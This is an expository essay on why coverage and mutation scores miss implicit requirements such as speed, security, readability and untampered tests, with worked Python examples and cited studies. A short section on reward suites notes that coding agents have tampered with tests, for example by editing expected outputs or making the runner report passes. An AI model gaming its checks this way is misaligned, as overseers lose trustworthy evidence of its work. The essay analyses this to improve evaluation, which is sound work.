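# Implicit software requirements that coverage and mutation analysis cannot measure

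## What coverage and mutation scores measure

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares what it does with what it should do. A test suite is a collection of tests for one program. Nobody can try every possible input, so developers use adequacy measures to judge how thorough a suite is. The two best known are coverage, the share of the program that the tests execute, and the mutation score, the share of small deliberate faults that make at least one test fail.

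Coverage and mutation scores both measure how well the tests check the program's output. Users also want software to be fast enough and secure, and the programmers who inherit it want to be able to read and change it. Such an expectation is an implicit requirement when it appears in neither the written task nor the tests. Implicit requirements matter whenever someone accepts code because its tests pass. This now includes training language models to write code, where the test result is often the reward.

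### One function and three tests

The Python function below takes a list and returns its items without repeats, in the order in which they first appear.

```python
def unique(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

Three tests go with it:

```python
assert unique([]) == []
assert unique([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]
assert unique([2, 1, 2]) == [2, 1]
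```

Each test pairs an input with an expected output. The expected output is the test's oracle, which is whatever decides if a run was right. An oracle can also be a person looking at a chart or a second program that computes the same thing. Finding one is often the hard part. *Teralizer* (Glock, Bauer and Pinzger, 2025), a paper about a tool that widens existing Java tests to more inputs, treats deciding what a program should return on a new input as a central obstacle. For `unique`, somebody had to decide that `[2, 1, 2]` should give `[2, 1]` and not the sorted `[1, 2]`.

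Coverage does not depend on the oracle. Line coverage, also known as statement coverage, is the share of executable lines that the suite runs at least once. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur during the run. An `if` has two outcomes, true and false, and a loop has two, taking another item or stopping. The second test alone gives `unique` 100% line and branch coverage. The first `1` is new, so the condition is true and the `append` line runs. The second `1` is a repeat, so the condition is false. The function then appends the `2`, the loop stops at the end of the list, and the function returns.

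Suppose we remove the expected outputs from the tests and keep only the three calls. Every line and branch still runs, so coverage is still 100%, but the tests can now detect only crashes.

### Mutation analysis

Mutation analysis evaluates a test suite by deliberately putting faults into the program and checking whether any test fails. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. A tool applies mutation operators, which are fixed rules for altering source code, such as changing `+` to `-` or `<` to `<=`. Each altered copy of the program is a mutant. The tool discards the mutants that do not compile and runs the whole suite on each of the others. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails; otherwise, the mutant survives.

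A mutant may survive because the tests are weak, or because there is nothing for them to find. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give a short example. A loop starts a counter at 0, adds one on each pass and stops when the counter `== 10`. Change `==` to `>=` and the loop still stops at exactly the same moment, because the counter cannot pass 10 without first being 10. This is an equivalent mutant: it gives the same outputs as the original on every input, so no output test can kill it. (It may still differ from the original in ways that matter to someone, such as speed.) Equivalent mutants come out of the count, which leaves

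$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

Here are five mutants of `unique` and the result of each test on each of them.

| Change to `unique` | What it now returns | `[]` | `[1, 1, 2]` | `[2, 1, 2]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the membership test: `if x in out` | always `[]` | passes | fails | fails |
| Make the condition always true | a copy of the input | passes | fails | fails |
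| Make the condition always false | always `[]` | passes | fails | fails |
| Delete the `append` (leaving `pass`) | always `[]` | passes | fails | fails |
| Return `None` instead of `out` | `None` | fails | fails | fails |

The suite kills all five mutants. Each gave a different result from the original on at least one test, so none is equivalent and the score is 5 / (5 − 0), or 100%.

That score is a little less impressive than it looks. The second test alone kills all five mutants. Three of the five always return an empty list, which makes them what Bartocci and colleagues call duplicates, so the suite has rejected only three distinct wrong behaviours. The third test adds nothing to the score, but it is the only one that would reject a version of `unique` that compares each item only with the one before it, or a version that returns its items sorted. A programmer could plausibly make either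 mistake. A mutation score depends on which operators are used to create the mutants, and none of the operators used here produces either mistake.

The three bare calls, the ones without expected outputs, score 0/5 on the same mutants because all five mutants run without crashing. Killing a mutant takes four stages: the test must reach the changed line, the change must put the program into a different state, the difference must reach the output, and the oracle must check the part of the output that differs. Coverage measures only the first stage. For example, with the condition always true and the input `[1, 1, 2]`, the run reaches the `if`, adds a second `1` to `out`, and returns `[1, 1, 2]`. The bare call gets through the first three stages but fails the fourth because it doesn't check the output.

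Even a test with a sound oracle can miss faults if it tries too few inputs. Glock and colleagues use the example of the absolute-value function, which returns `x` when `x >= 0` and `-x` otherwise. If the condition is changed to `x == 0`, a test that `abs(0)` equals 0 still passes, but `abs(5)` returns −5. Testing many non-negative inputs kills this mutant but can't change coverage, because in the original code they all follow the same path. When the tool widened automatically generated tests in this way on a benchmark of small numeric programs, mutation scores rose from 48–52% to 52–55%.

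The number of equivalent mutants in the formula is hard to determine because no algorithm can decide for every program whether a mutant is equivalent. In principle, a person has to inspect the surviving mutants. Large studies use a shortcut. Inozemtseva and Holmes counted every mutant that the developers' full suite failed to kill as equivalent. For Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft documents, this removed 9,630 of 27,565 mutants, or 35%. Under this rule, the full suite scores 100% by construction, however weak it is. A high mutation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study treated surviving mutants.

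### Why people trust the scores anyway

The argument for using mutants to evaluate tests rests on two assumptions, which Bartocci and colleagues state. The first is that competent programmers mostly write code that differs from the correct version by small mistakes. The second is that tests that catch simple faults also catch most complicated ones. If both hold, a test suite that detects many artificial faults should also detect many real ones.

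Coverage matters because a test cannot find a bug in a line it never runs. To find out how much more it indicates, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 suites at random from the developers' tests for five Java programs, the largest of 724,000 lines. They measured each suite's coverage and counted the mutants it killed. Suites with higher coverage generally killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation fell to low or moderate. It dropped from between 0.80 and 0.85 to roughly zero for Joda Time, a date library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI. Stricter kinds of coverage added hardly any information beyond line coverage. The researchers concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, but that high coverage is no evidence of an effective suite.

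That paper is widely cited, but its method is open to dispute. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) argue that comparing random suites of a fixed size is misleading, because developers do not write tests to reach a count. Coverage and size also rise together, so holding size fixed is bound to weaken the correlation between coverage and fault detection. Chen and colleagues used 231 real bugs instead of mutants. They added tests one at a time, choosing each because it raised coverage or killed a new mutant, and compared the result with the same number of tests picked at random. Both ways of choosing did better than random selection. Choosing by coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants until coverage could rise no further, and the best results came from switching to mutants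 at that point.

So coverage is more useful than the 2014 paper's title suggests, at least for choosing which test to write next. But high coverage is still poor evidence that a suite detects bugs well. When Chen and colleagues reduced suites to a subset that kept full coverage, the suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect the bugs. When they reduced suites to a subset that killed the same mutants, most kept that ability.

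### Test suites as rewards

A coding agent is a language model that writes and edits code and runs commands with limited supervision. A reward suite is a test suite whose result is used as the training reward or acceptance rule for such an agent. Because training reinforces whatever passes, a gap in a reward suite can shape the agent's behavior, whereas a gap in an ordinary project's tests only lets through the occasional bug.

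This gives the strength of a suite a new kind of value, and researchers have begun to use mutation scores to get it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, trained a model to write tests one after another. A new test earns a reward only if it kills mutants that all the earlier tests missed. A test that runs properly and kills nothing new costs a penalty, which grows as the suite gets longer. On HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems, the resulting suites killed 74.03% of mutants, against 45.53% for CodeRM-8B, an earlier test-writing model, and they did it with about six tests per problem where CodeRM-8B used between seven and eight. (The denominator here is all mutants; the researchers tried to filter out equivalent ones beforehand.)

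They then used the suites to choose among ten candidate programs for each problem. The chosen program was correct 48.78% of the time, against 45.73% with CodeRM-8B's tests and about 22.5% with a random pick. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the lead over CodeRM-8B is five problems. With twenty candidates, it is two. A 28-point gain in mutation score led to only a small gain in picking the right program, and the paper gives little reason to expect mutation score gains to help more elsewhere. "Correct" in this experiment means that the program passes the benchmark's own output tests, so a slow or unreadable program that passes them counts as fully correct.

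### Requirements with no expected output

A killed mutant does not show that the tests check a requirement, even when the requirement is written down. Bartocci and colleagues tested a model of an automatic transmission whose engine speed and vehicle speed had to stay below set limits. In several tests, a mutant's speeds differed from the original's but stayed within their limits. Ordinary mutation analysis counts that mutant as killed because the output changed, even though a tester who checked only the limits would have found nothing wrong.

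Most requirements are even further from what the tests check. The standard catalogue, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, *Systems and software engineering*, divides software product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Safety is new in this edition. Interaction capability roughly corresponds to usability in the previous edition, and flexibility to portability.

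An assertion such as `unique([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]` falls under functional suitability, which the standard defines by the "stated and implied needs" of the intended users. Functional suitability has three parts: completeness (the product covers all its users' tasks), correctness (its results are accurate) and appropriateness (its functions help people get those tasks done). The assertion checks only correctness, and only for one input. The other eight characteristics each have parts too. Performance efficiency, for example, covers response time, use of resources such as memory, and the largest load the product can bear.

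Output tests can also catch some failures under the other headings. A crash, for example, is a failure of reliability, and any test that triggers it will fail. But someone first has to think of the requirement and put it in a form that a test can check. The standard is also a model of products, so none of its nine headings is meant to cover conduct, such as whether the programmer or agent got the tests to pass by editing them.

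`unique` has full line coverage, full branch coverage and a mutation score of 5/5. Its three tests don't check how long it takes with a million distinct items, or whether the next programmer will understand it. A longer suite and more mutants might eventually bring such properties into the score, but some of them may be impossible to express as an expected output.

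## How to tell whether a requirement is beyond these measures

Coverage and mutation analysis can fail to measure a requirement for four reasons. A program that breaks the requirement may still give all the right outputs. The fault may be missing code. The violation may appear only in a comparison between runs. Or the author may have changed the tests instead of the program. Some requirements fall under two of these reasons.

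### Programs with the same outputs

Here are two more ways to write `unique`, the function that removes repeats from a list.

```python
def unique_dict(xs):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))

def unique_slice(xs):
    return [x for i, x in enumerate(xs) if x not in xs[:i]]
```

For any list of numbers or strings, `unique_slice` and `unique_dict` both return what the original returns, but their speeds are very different. On a million distinct items, the original compares each item with all the items before it, about 500 billion comparisons in total. `unique_slice` makes the same comparisons and also copies part of the list each time. `unique_dict` does about a million dictionary lookups, each of which takes roughly the same time however large the dictionary is.

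An output test checks only the returned value, so all three versions must pass or fail it together. This is true of every possible output test, so a longer suite won't help. If a mutation tool turned `unique_dict` into `unique_slice`, the result would be an equivalent mutant, which the analyst would remove from the score.

Coverage can differ between such programs because it depends on how the code is laid out. Suppose the suite contains only the empty-list test. It runs three of the five lines in the body of the original (60%) and all the lines in each of the other two (100%). Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proposed axioms for adequacy measures. One of them, which University of Maryland lecture slides list as antiextensionality, requires that there be at least one pair of equivalent programs for which the same tests are adequate for one program and inadequate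 for the other. But the percentages don't show which program is better, since the fastest and slowest versions here both get 100%.

The same argument applies to everything in the source code that matters to a reader but doesn't affect the result. Someone could rename `out` to `q7`, or paste the function into six files instead of importing it, and every output test would still pass.

### Missing code

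```python
def delete_account(user, account):
    account.delete()
```

Suppose a function deletes an account without checking who owns it, so any user can delete any account. A test that deletes an account as its owner and checks that the account is gone covers every line of the function, which has no branches. The test also kills the obvious mutant, which removes the call to `delete`. Neither measure reveals the missing ownership check, because there is no line to cover or mutate.

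Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) describes a function call that returns an error code for a fatal error, a recoverable error or success. The program handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests for the fatal error and for success reach 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error looks redundant because it adds no coverage, but it is the only one of the three that exposes the bug.

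Unlike a slow program, a program with a missing check gives a wrong output on some input, so an ordinary test can catch it. For example, a test can try to delete an account as someone other than its owner and check that the program refuses. But neither coverage nor mutation analysis gives anyone a reason to write that test.

Both measures would show that a test is missing if the developer applied them to the correct program, which starts with `if user.id != account.owner_id: raise PermissionError`. The owner's test never makes that condition true, so branch coverage is incomplete, and a mutant that disables the condition survives. Someone who has a correct reference solution, as the makers of coding benchmarks usually do, can measure the suite on it and find gaps that would let incomplete submissions through. This only works for code that the reference contains. *Faults of Omission* (Marick,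 2000) separates coding omissions from design omissions and requirements omissions. A reference solution helps with coding omissions, but if nobody thought of the requirement, the reference will lack the code too.

Using mutants of an incomplete program to generate tests can make its bugs harder to fix. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era*, a security firm's announcement of two mutation tools, gives the example of a mutant that changes `priority >= 2` to `priority > 2`. A coding agent can kill it with a test asserting that priority 2 triggers an action. If `>=` was the bug, that test will fail when someone corrects it. Similarly, an agent that writes tests from the current behavior of `delete_account` might assert that a stranger can delete someone else's account.

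### Requirements about several runs

The next function compares a guess with a secret password and stops at the first character that differs.

```python
def matches(guess, secret):
    if len(guess) != len(secret):
        return False
    for g, s in zip(guess, secret):
        if g != s:
            return False
    return True
```

If the secret is `tiger`, the guess `zebra` fails after one comparison, `tulip` after two and `tibia` after three. All three calls correctly return `False`, and none of them takes too long. But an attacker who can time the calls learns how many of the first letters are right. The attacker tries each possible first letter, keeps the one that takes longest, and moves on to the second. With perfect timing, a password of five lower-case letters takes at most 26 × 5 = 130 guesses. Without timing, it could take 26⁵, or almost 12 million. (Real timings are noisy, so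 a real attacker would have to repeat each guess many times.)

A program can violate some requirements even though no single run is wrong. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give a general account of such requirements in *Hyperproperties*. They call the record of one run a trace and model a program as the set $T$ of all traces it can produce. A trace property is a set $P$ of acceptable traces, and the program satisfies it if $T \subseteq P$, meaning that each run is acceptable on its own. One of their examples is the rule that a program must not write to the network after reading a file. A hyperproperty is a set $\mathbf{H}$ of acceptable *sets* of traces, and the program satisfies it if $T \in \mathbf{H}$. Whether one run is acceptable can then depend on the other runs.

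The password function should take a time that reveals nothing beyond the answer:

$$\forall t, t' \in T:\quad \text{guess}(t)=\text{guess}(t') \,\wedge\, \text{answer}(t)=\text{answer}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{time}(t)=\text{time}(t')$$

Suppose the guess is `tulip` in two runs, and the secret is `tiger` in one and `zebra` in the other. Both answers are `False`, but the first run makes two comparisons and the second makes one. The pair violates the requirement, though neither run does so alone. All the information-flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider investigated were hyperproperties.

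A requirement that the mean response time stay below one second is a trace property if the mean is taken within each run. If the mean is taken over all runs, the requirement is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

The password leak also falls under the first reason, since a version that always compares every character returns the same answers. But a time limit on every test would catch a very slow program and miss this leak. Other leaks are in the outputs themselves. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second program always outputs the secret bit, which violates the policy. The first program could have produced any of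 the same outputs, and an oracle that accepts either 0 or 1 will always pass the second program.

A test can run the program twice and compare the results, but then it no longer checks one input against one expected output.

### Changes to the tests or the machine

Bartocci and colleagues define a mutation operator as a function that takes a program and a location in it. The harness (the tests, test runner, scoring code and machine environment) stays fixed. This is sensible for evaluating the tests, but it means that no mutant represents tampering, where the program's author changes the harness to get a better verdict.

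If someone deletes the third of the three tests for `unique`, coverage and the mutation score both stay at 100%, although the suite can no longer reject a version that returns its items sorted. A programmer or agent could also change an expected output, set the runner to skip failing tests, or replace the clock that a timing test reads. Coding agents have tampered with tests in practice, so this is a real gap in a reward suite.

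### Four screening questions

Each reason gives a question to ask about a requirement:

1. Could two programs give the same outputs on every input, while only one of them meets the requirement?
2. Could a program violate the requirement because some code is missing?
3. Does it take a comparison between runs to find a violation?
4. Could the author violate the requirement by changing the harness?

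If any answer is yes, a high coverage or mutation score is poor evidence that the submitted program meets the requirement. If all four answers are no, the requirement concerns the output of existing code, and better tests or more mutants have a fair chance of addressing it.

The table applies the questions to ten requirements. Each answer is for the violation in the second column, because another violation of the same requirement might have different answers.

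| Requirement | Example of a violation | Same outputs? | Missing code? | Several runs? | Harness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | `unique` takes hours on a million items | yes | no | no | no |
| Memory | The program loads a whole file to count its lines | yes | no | no | no |
| No injection | A user's text goes into a database query unescaped and changes the query | no | yes | no | no |
| Authorisation | A stranger can delete an account | no | yes | no | no |
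| No secret-dependent timing | A password check stops at the first wrong letter | yes | no | yes | no |
| No duplicated code | The same 20 lines appear in six files | yes | no | no | no |
| Clear naming | A list of customers has the name `q7` | yes | no | no | no |
| No unrelated edits | A one-line fix also reformats 40 files | yes | no | no | no |
| Tests left alone | The author changes an expected output | no | no | no | yes |
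| Environment left alone | The test runner reports every test as passed | no | no | no | yes |

Injection and missing authorisation are the easiest to deal with, because an ordinary output test is enough once someone has thought of the attack. They are on the list only because coverage and mutation scores are unlikely to prompt anyone to think of it. Requirements with a yes under "Same outputs?" are harder, since no output test can detect a violation. Latency and memory have to be measured, and someone probably has to read the code to judge naming. Checking for unrelated edits requires comparing the old version with the new one, because the final program alone doesn't show what changed.

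Latency also depends on more than the function the tests exercise. Shore points out in *Don't Measure Unit Test Code Coverage* that qualities such as reliability and performance come from the system as a whole, so a codebase with 100% coverage can still have problems with them.

### What stronger output tests repair

Better output tests can fix many problems, including some omissions. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROBE, a tool for strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task includes a description of the issue, the developers' fix and the tests they wrote for it. A coding agent gets credit if its fix passes the tests.

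PROBE starts by altering the developers' fix. It applies 32 conventional mutation operators and asks a language model for plausible but slightly wrong versions that would still pass the tests. After filtering out versions that seem equivalent to the fix, it runs the existing tests on the rest. When an altered version survives those tests, a model writes new ones to tell it apart from the real fix. PROBE keeps a new test only if it passes on the real fix, fails on at least one survivor, and still passes when the real fix is rewritten in ways that preserve its behavior.

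In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered version passed every existing test. The conventional operators alone produced survivors in only 50 tasks. The model could read the tests and was instructed to get past them, so the 77% measures how many test suites can be beaten deliberately, and typical mistakes may get through less often. The figure also depends partly on a model's judgment that the survivors really differ from the fix. PROBE found tests that met all its conditions for 211 tasks (42%), which is a firmer lower figure.

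When Li and colleagues ran the 1,014 new tests on the top ten agents' fixes, each agent's share of resolved tasks fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The two leading agents both dropped from 79.2% to 75.0%. The tests rejected 329 fixes that had counted as correct. The researchers inspected 66 of these and judged them invalid, though they describe one rejection as ambiguous. UTBoost, an earlier tool for the same purpose, rejected 129 fixes, and only 14 fixes were on both lists. With so little overlap, there are probably many wrong fixes that neither tool has found.

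Mutation analysis can find code missing from a fix when somebody else has already written that code. One of the rejected fixes had such an omission. The issue was a request to change the output format of a Django function, `escape()`, which required a matching change to `urlize()`, a second function that reads that output. An agent called Trae changed only `escape()`, and its fix passed the developers' tests because none of them ran `urlize()` on the result. PROBE altered the `urlize()` part of the developers' fix, found that the altered version still passed those tests, and produced a test that ran both functions. Trae's fix failed this new test.

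By design, PROBE cannot detect bad code structure. To check a new test, it renames variables, swaps operands, turns `for` loops into `while` loops and rewrites list comprehensions as ordinary loops. If the test fails on any of these rewrites, PROBE drops it. It also drops tests that a model judges to be checking implementation details. Together, the two filters removed 23% of the candidate tests. Filtering them out is sensible, because an output test should not reject a correct program for its variable names, but improving tests this way will never make them check readability. PROBE also discards runs that time out, because it treats timeouts as unrelated to the program's logic. Its instructions to the model forbid changes to the tests.

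### Real faults that mutants miss

Mutation analysis also misses some faults that do change the output. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examines 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, the study compared a test suite with and without the test that exposed the bug. It counted the bug as coupled to the mutants if adding that test killed at least one more mutant. If the test killed no more mutants, a developer trying to raise the mutation score would have had no reason to write it.

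By this standard, 73% of the bugs were coupled to mutants and 95 bugs (27%) were not. The researchers examined each of the 95:

- For 25 bugs, a stronger version of an existing operator would have worked. For example, the tool could delete ordinary statements but not a `return` or a `break`.
- For 7 bugs, a new operator would have worked. In four of these, the programmer had left out a method call that should have processed a value, such as the call that escapes text before it goes into a web page.
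- For 63 bugs, or about 17% of the total, the researchers could find no suitable operator. In 37 of these, the algorithm itself was wrong and the developers had to rewrite or modify it. Others involved surplus code, numerical overflow or a call to the wrong one of two similar methods.

The 73% is probably too high for someone who has only the faulty program. Just and colleagues created their mutants from the *fixed* version, which already contained any code missing from the faulty one. Their sample also leaves out most of the requirements in the table above, because they kept only bugs that an automated test could trigger. The study therefore shows how well mutants represent faults that tests can find, but not how many violations of other kinds exist. For the faults it covers, mutation score predicted whether a suite would detect a real bug better than statement coverage did, even after the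 researchers allowed for differences in coverage.

### Changing the mutants and the kill rule

Defenders of mutation analysis can reply that most of these limits come from the usual operators and the usual rule for killing a mutant, both of which developers can change. I would accept most of this argument if they also stated how much more somebody has to specify for each change.

The operators are the easier of the two to change. Beller, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*, derived operators from past bugs and crashes at Facebook by reversing the fixes. The most common crash fix added a check that a value is not null, so the reversed operator removes such a check. This imitates a forgotten check, but only where the code already has one. Between 60% and 70% of the resulting mutants survived Facebook's tests, compared with the 15% that Google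 had reported for conventional mutants. Other researchers have built mutants that slow a program down or open a security hole.

Bartocci and colleagues changed the kill rule. In their property-based mutation testing, the tester first writes the requirement as a formal property, $\varphi$. A test $\varphi$-kills a mutant if the original program's output satisfies $\varphi$ and the mutant's output violates it. A different output is no longer enough. The score becomes

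$$\text{MS}_\varphi = \frac{\text{mutants that the suite } \varphi\text{-kills}}{\text{mutants that some possible test could } \varphi\text{-kill}}$$

They tried this on two simulated control systems, an automatic transmission with speed limits and an aircraft's elevator controller that had to bring the elevator close to the commanded position within a set time. On the transmission, a suite of varied random tests killed all 47 killable mutants under the ordinary rule but made only 25 of them (53%) break a speed limit. On the elevator controller, the ordinary score was 89% and the property-based score was 47%. Suites that a tool generated specifically to violate the property scored 57% and 42%. Two models are a small sample, but drops this large suggest that an ordinary mutation score can be a poor guide even for a precisely written requirement.

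The elevator property is about time, which the simulator records as part of the output. The same method could work for `unique`. The record of each run would include its duration, $\varphi$ would be "finishes within one second", and a mutation operator would replace the dictionary lookup with a list search. The resulting mutant is equivalent under the ordinary rule, but a test with a million distinct items kills it under the new one.

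Requirements that escape for the other reasons need further changes. To find missing code, the tester needs a reference program that contains it. A $\varphi$-kill is defined on one test's output at a time, so detecting the password leak would require a new definition that compares pairs of runs. To represent tampering, the operators would have to alter the tests and the runner, and a kill would mean that a separate check detected the alteration.

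With these extensions, mutation analysis can test the separate checks. A team that has a timing limit can create slow mutants to check whether the limit catches them. The team still has to choose the limit and build the measurement first, and a high ordinary mutation score doesn't show that it has done so. For clear naming, it is hard to see what $\varphi$ would be. A rule can reject one-letter names, but it takes a reader who understands the program to notice that `customers` is a bad name for a list of invoices.

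## Checking performance

Because `unique` compares each distinct item with all the ones before it, a list of $n$ distinct items takes

$$0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. That is 3 for a list of three items and about 5 billion for a list of 100,000. The version below also keeps the items in a set. A set calculates from an item's value (its hash) where the item should be, so it doesn't have to search.

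```python
def unique_set(xs):
    seen = set()
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

On 100,000 items, `unique_set` does 100,000 lookups. If a comparison takes 20 nanoseconds, `unique` needs about 100 seconds for the same list, while `unique_set` finishes in a small fraction of a second. As with `unique_dict`, the outputs match those of `unique`. (The exception is items that Python can't hash, such as lists: `unique_set` crashes on a list of lists.)

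To detect the difference, a separate check has to measure the resources a run uses. Someone must choose the inputs, a metric, a reference for comparison and a threshold.

### Timeouts in mutation tools

Mutation tools already time their test runs, because a mutant may loop forever. The documentation of Blinky, a mutation tool for Scala, explains that the tool cannot determine whether a mutant contains an infinite loop, so it stops the run after a time limit. PIT, a mutation tool for Java, times each test on the original program first. By default, its limit for the same test on a mutant is

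$$1.25 \times \text{normal time} + 4{,}000 \text{ ms}$$

A test that normally takes 10 ms has a time limit of 4,012.5 ms, so a mutant can be 400 times slower than the original without reaching it. A one-second test allows a fivefold slowdown, and even a one-minute test allows a slowdown of 30%.

A timeout is also unreliable evidence that a mutant is slow. The first Java test to use a class has to load it, which can take several seconds, and according to PIT's FAQ, the tool may mistake this for an infinite loop. The same mutant can time out on one run and survive the next. The suggested remedy is to raise the timeout constant, which lets even slower mutants run without timing out. The FAQ also has instructions for excluding slow performance tests, because they can delay the analysis for hours.

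### Inputs that separate fast code from slow code

Many benchmarks meant to measure speed use inputs that are too small. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,538 short Python tasks from four benchmarks (EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury). Each task comes with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. The researchers ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, and the supposedly faster one was significantly faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.11%. Chance alone would produce about 77 significant differences at the 5% level, but 92 of the 94 differences were large, which is rare by chance. The other 1,444 tasks include those where the supposedly faster solution timed out or gave wrong answers.

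Le and colleagues then inspected 308 of the other 1,444 tasks. In 99 of them, the "faster" solution was identical to the ordinary one or differed only in ways that shouldn't affect speed, such as variable names. (EffiBench supplied 1,000 of the 1,538 tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had written its faster solutions.) In the remaining 209, the faster solution had a better algorithm or data structure, but the inputs were too small to show it. In 24 of these, the faster solution replaced a list with a set or a dictionary, as in `unique_set`.

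One Enamel task asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, while the faster one goes through the pairs and looks up the third number in a set. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, so the ordinary solution tries at most 20 groups and the faster one does at most 14 lookups. With 1,000 numbers, the maximums would be 166 million groups and half a million lookups.

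When language models wrote heavier tests for 1,345 of the tasks that had previously shown no difference, the new tests showed a significant speed-up in about a quarter of them. For many other tasks, the researchers expected a difference but nobody has measured one.

High coverage would not have exposed the problem, because a single test of `unique` with three items reaches 100%. *EffiBench-X* (2025), a benchmark that extends the comparison to six programming languages, reports that its tests reach 100% line and branch coverage and presents this as confirmation that they validate efficiency. The test inputs may well be large enough to do so, but the coverage figure is not evidence that they are.

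Even a large input may not be enough. On a list of 100,000 ones, `unique` keeps a single item and makes 99,999 comparisons, so it looks fast. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, present WEDGE, a tool that looks for the inputs on which a particular program is slow. It works in four steps:

1. WEDGE takes two similar inputs, one of which makes the program execute far more instructions, and counts how often each line runs on each input.
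2. A language model compares the counts and writes conditions that seem to cause the slowness. For some sorting routines, the condition might be that the list arrives in reverse order.
3. The model inserts these conditions into the program as `if` statements.
4. A fuzzer, which repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that reach new code, searches for inputs that satisfy the conditions.

This makes coverage a useful guide to performance, but only because the model has first turned the slow cases into branches.

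Yang and colleagues tested WEDGE on 33,020 C++ programs from programming competitions. On average, its inputs made the programs execute 84.5% more instructions than inputs from EvalPerf's method, which mainly makes inputs larger. The gain varied considerably between programs, since the median slowdown relative to the competitions' own tests was almost the same, at 1.65 times for WEDGE and 1.63 times for EvalPerf's method.

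### A reference to compare with

A limit in seconds is simple, but the same code may meet it on one machine and miss it on another. Most benchmarks therefore compare the code with a reference solution run on the same machine. Any improvement passes if the reference is the old, slow code, but the check is much stricter if the reference is an expert's optimized version.

A check can also use several references. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which introduced EvalPerf, sorts existing solutions into groups of similar speed and keeps one from each group. A new solution's score is the share of existing solutions that it matches or beats. This score is more informative than a pass or fail, but somebody has to collect solutions of many different speeds first.

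For whole projects, developers' past optimizations can serve as references. The coding-agent benchmarks GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency give an agent the code from before an optimization and compare the agent's patch with the developers'. In GSO (Shetty, Jain et al., 2025), the agent also receives a performance test that defines what to speed up. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes GSO's results, a patch succeeds if it achieves at least 95% of the human speed-up.

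### Time, instructions and memory

Wall-clock time, meaning how long the user waits, is the most direct thing to measure. It varies between runs of the same code because other processes compete for the processor and the disk. When Yang and colleagues ran each program five times, running time varied by 12% on average, while the number of instructions the processor executed varied by 0.03%. They attribute most of the timing noise to reading input files.

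The paper calls both figures "variance". If they are standard deviations as a share of the mean, they determine how many runs a check needs. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs of each version is about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

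To detect a 5% slowdown from running times, the team needs 15.7 × (12/5)², or 91 runs of each version. With instruction counts, one run of each is enough. Detecting a 20% slowdown takes only 6 timed runs of each version, but detecting a 1% slowdown takes more than 2,200. The formula assumes that running times vary independently and follow a bell curve. Real timings include occasional very slow runs, so a careful team would plan for more runs than the formula gives.

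At this noise level, the 30 runs that Le and colleagues used would reliably detect a difference of about 9%. EffiBench and Mercury originally timed each solution once, which is enough only if one solution takes about 50% longer than the other. In one Mercury task, the supposedly faster solution only reorders the conditions, and Le and colleagues found no significant difference between the two solutions over 30 runs.

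Instruction counts are misleading when a program's speed depends mainly on other things. They leave out time spent waiting, so a program that makes a thousand separate database requests can have a low count and still be slow. They also give every instruction equal weight, although fetching a value from main memory can take a hundred times as long as adding two numbers already in the processor. And if a program splits its work over eight processor cores, the user waits less but the count doesn't fall.

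The choice between instruction count and running time can change the result considerably. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of PIE, a set of language models trained to make C++ programs faster. On the competitions' own tests, one of these models made 4.4% of programs at least 10% faster by instruction count, but 56.5% by running time. With WEDGE's inputs, the figures were 30.4% and 60.9%. Noise probably explains part of the gap, but if the times were also averages of five runs, noise of 12% would make only about one unchanged program in eleven look 10% faster. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review that includes new experiments, reports a similar disagreement. In about half the cases, techniques for making generated code more efficient reduced its running time but not its instruction count.

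Instruction counts are better than timings for catching small slowdowns in code that mostly computes. A team that cares about how long users wait also needs to measure elapsed time, even if that takes many runs.

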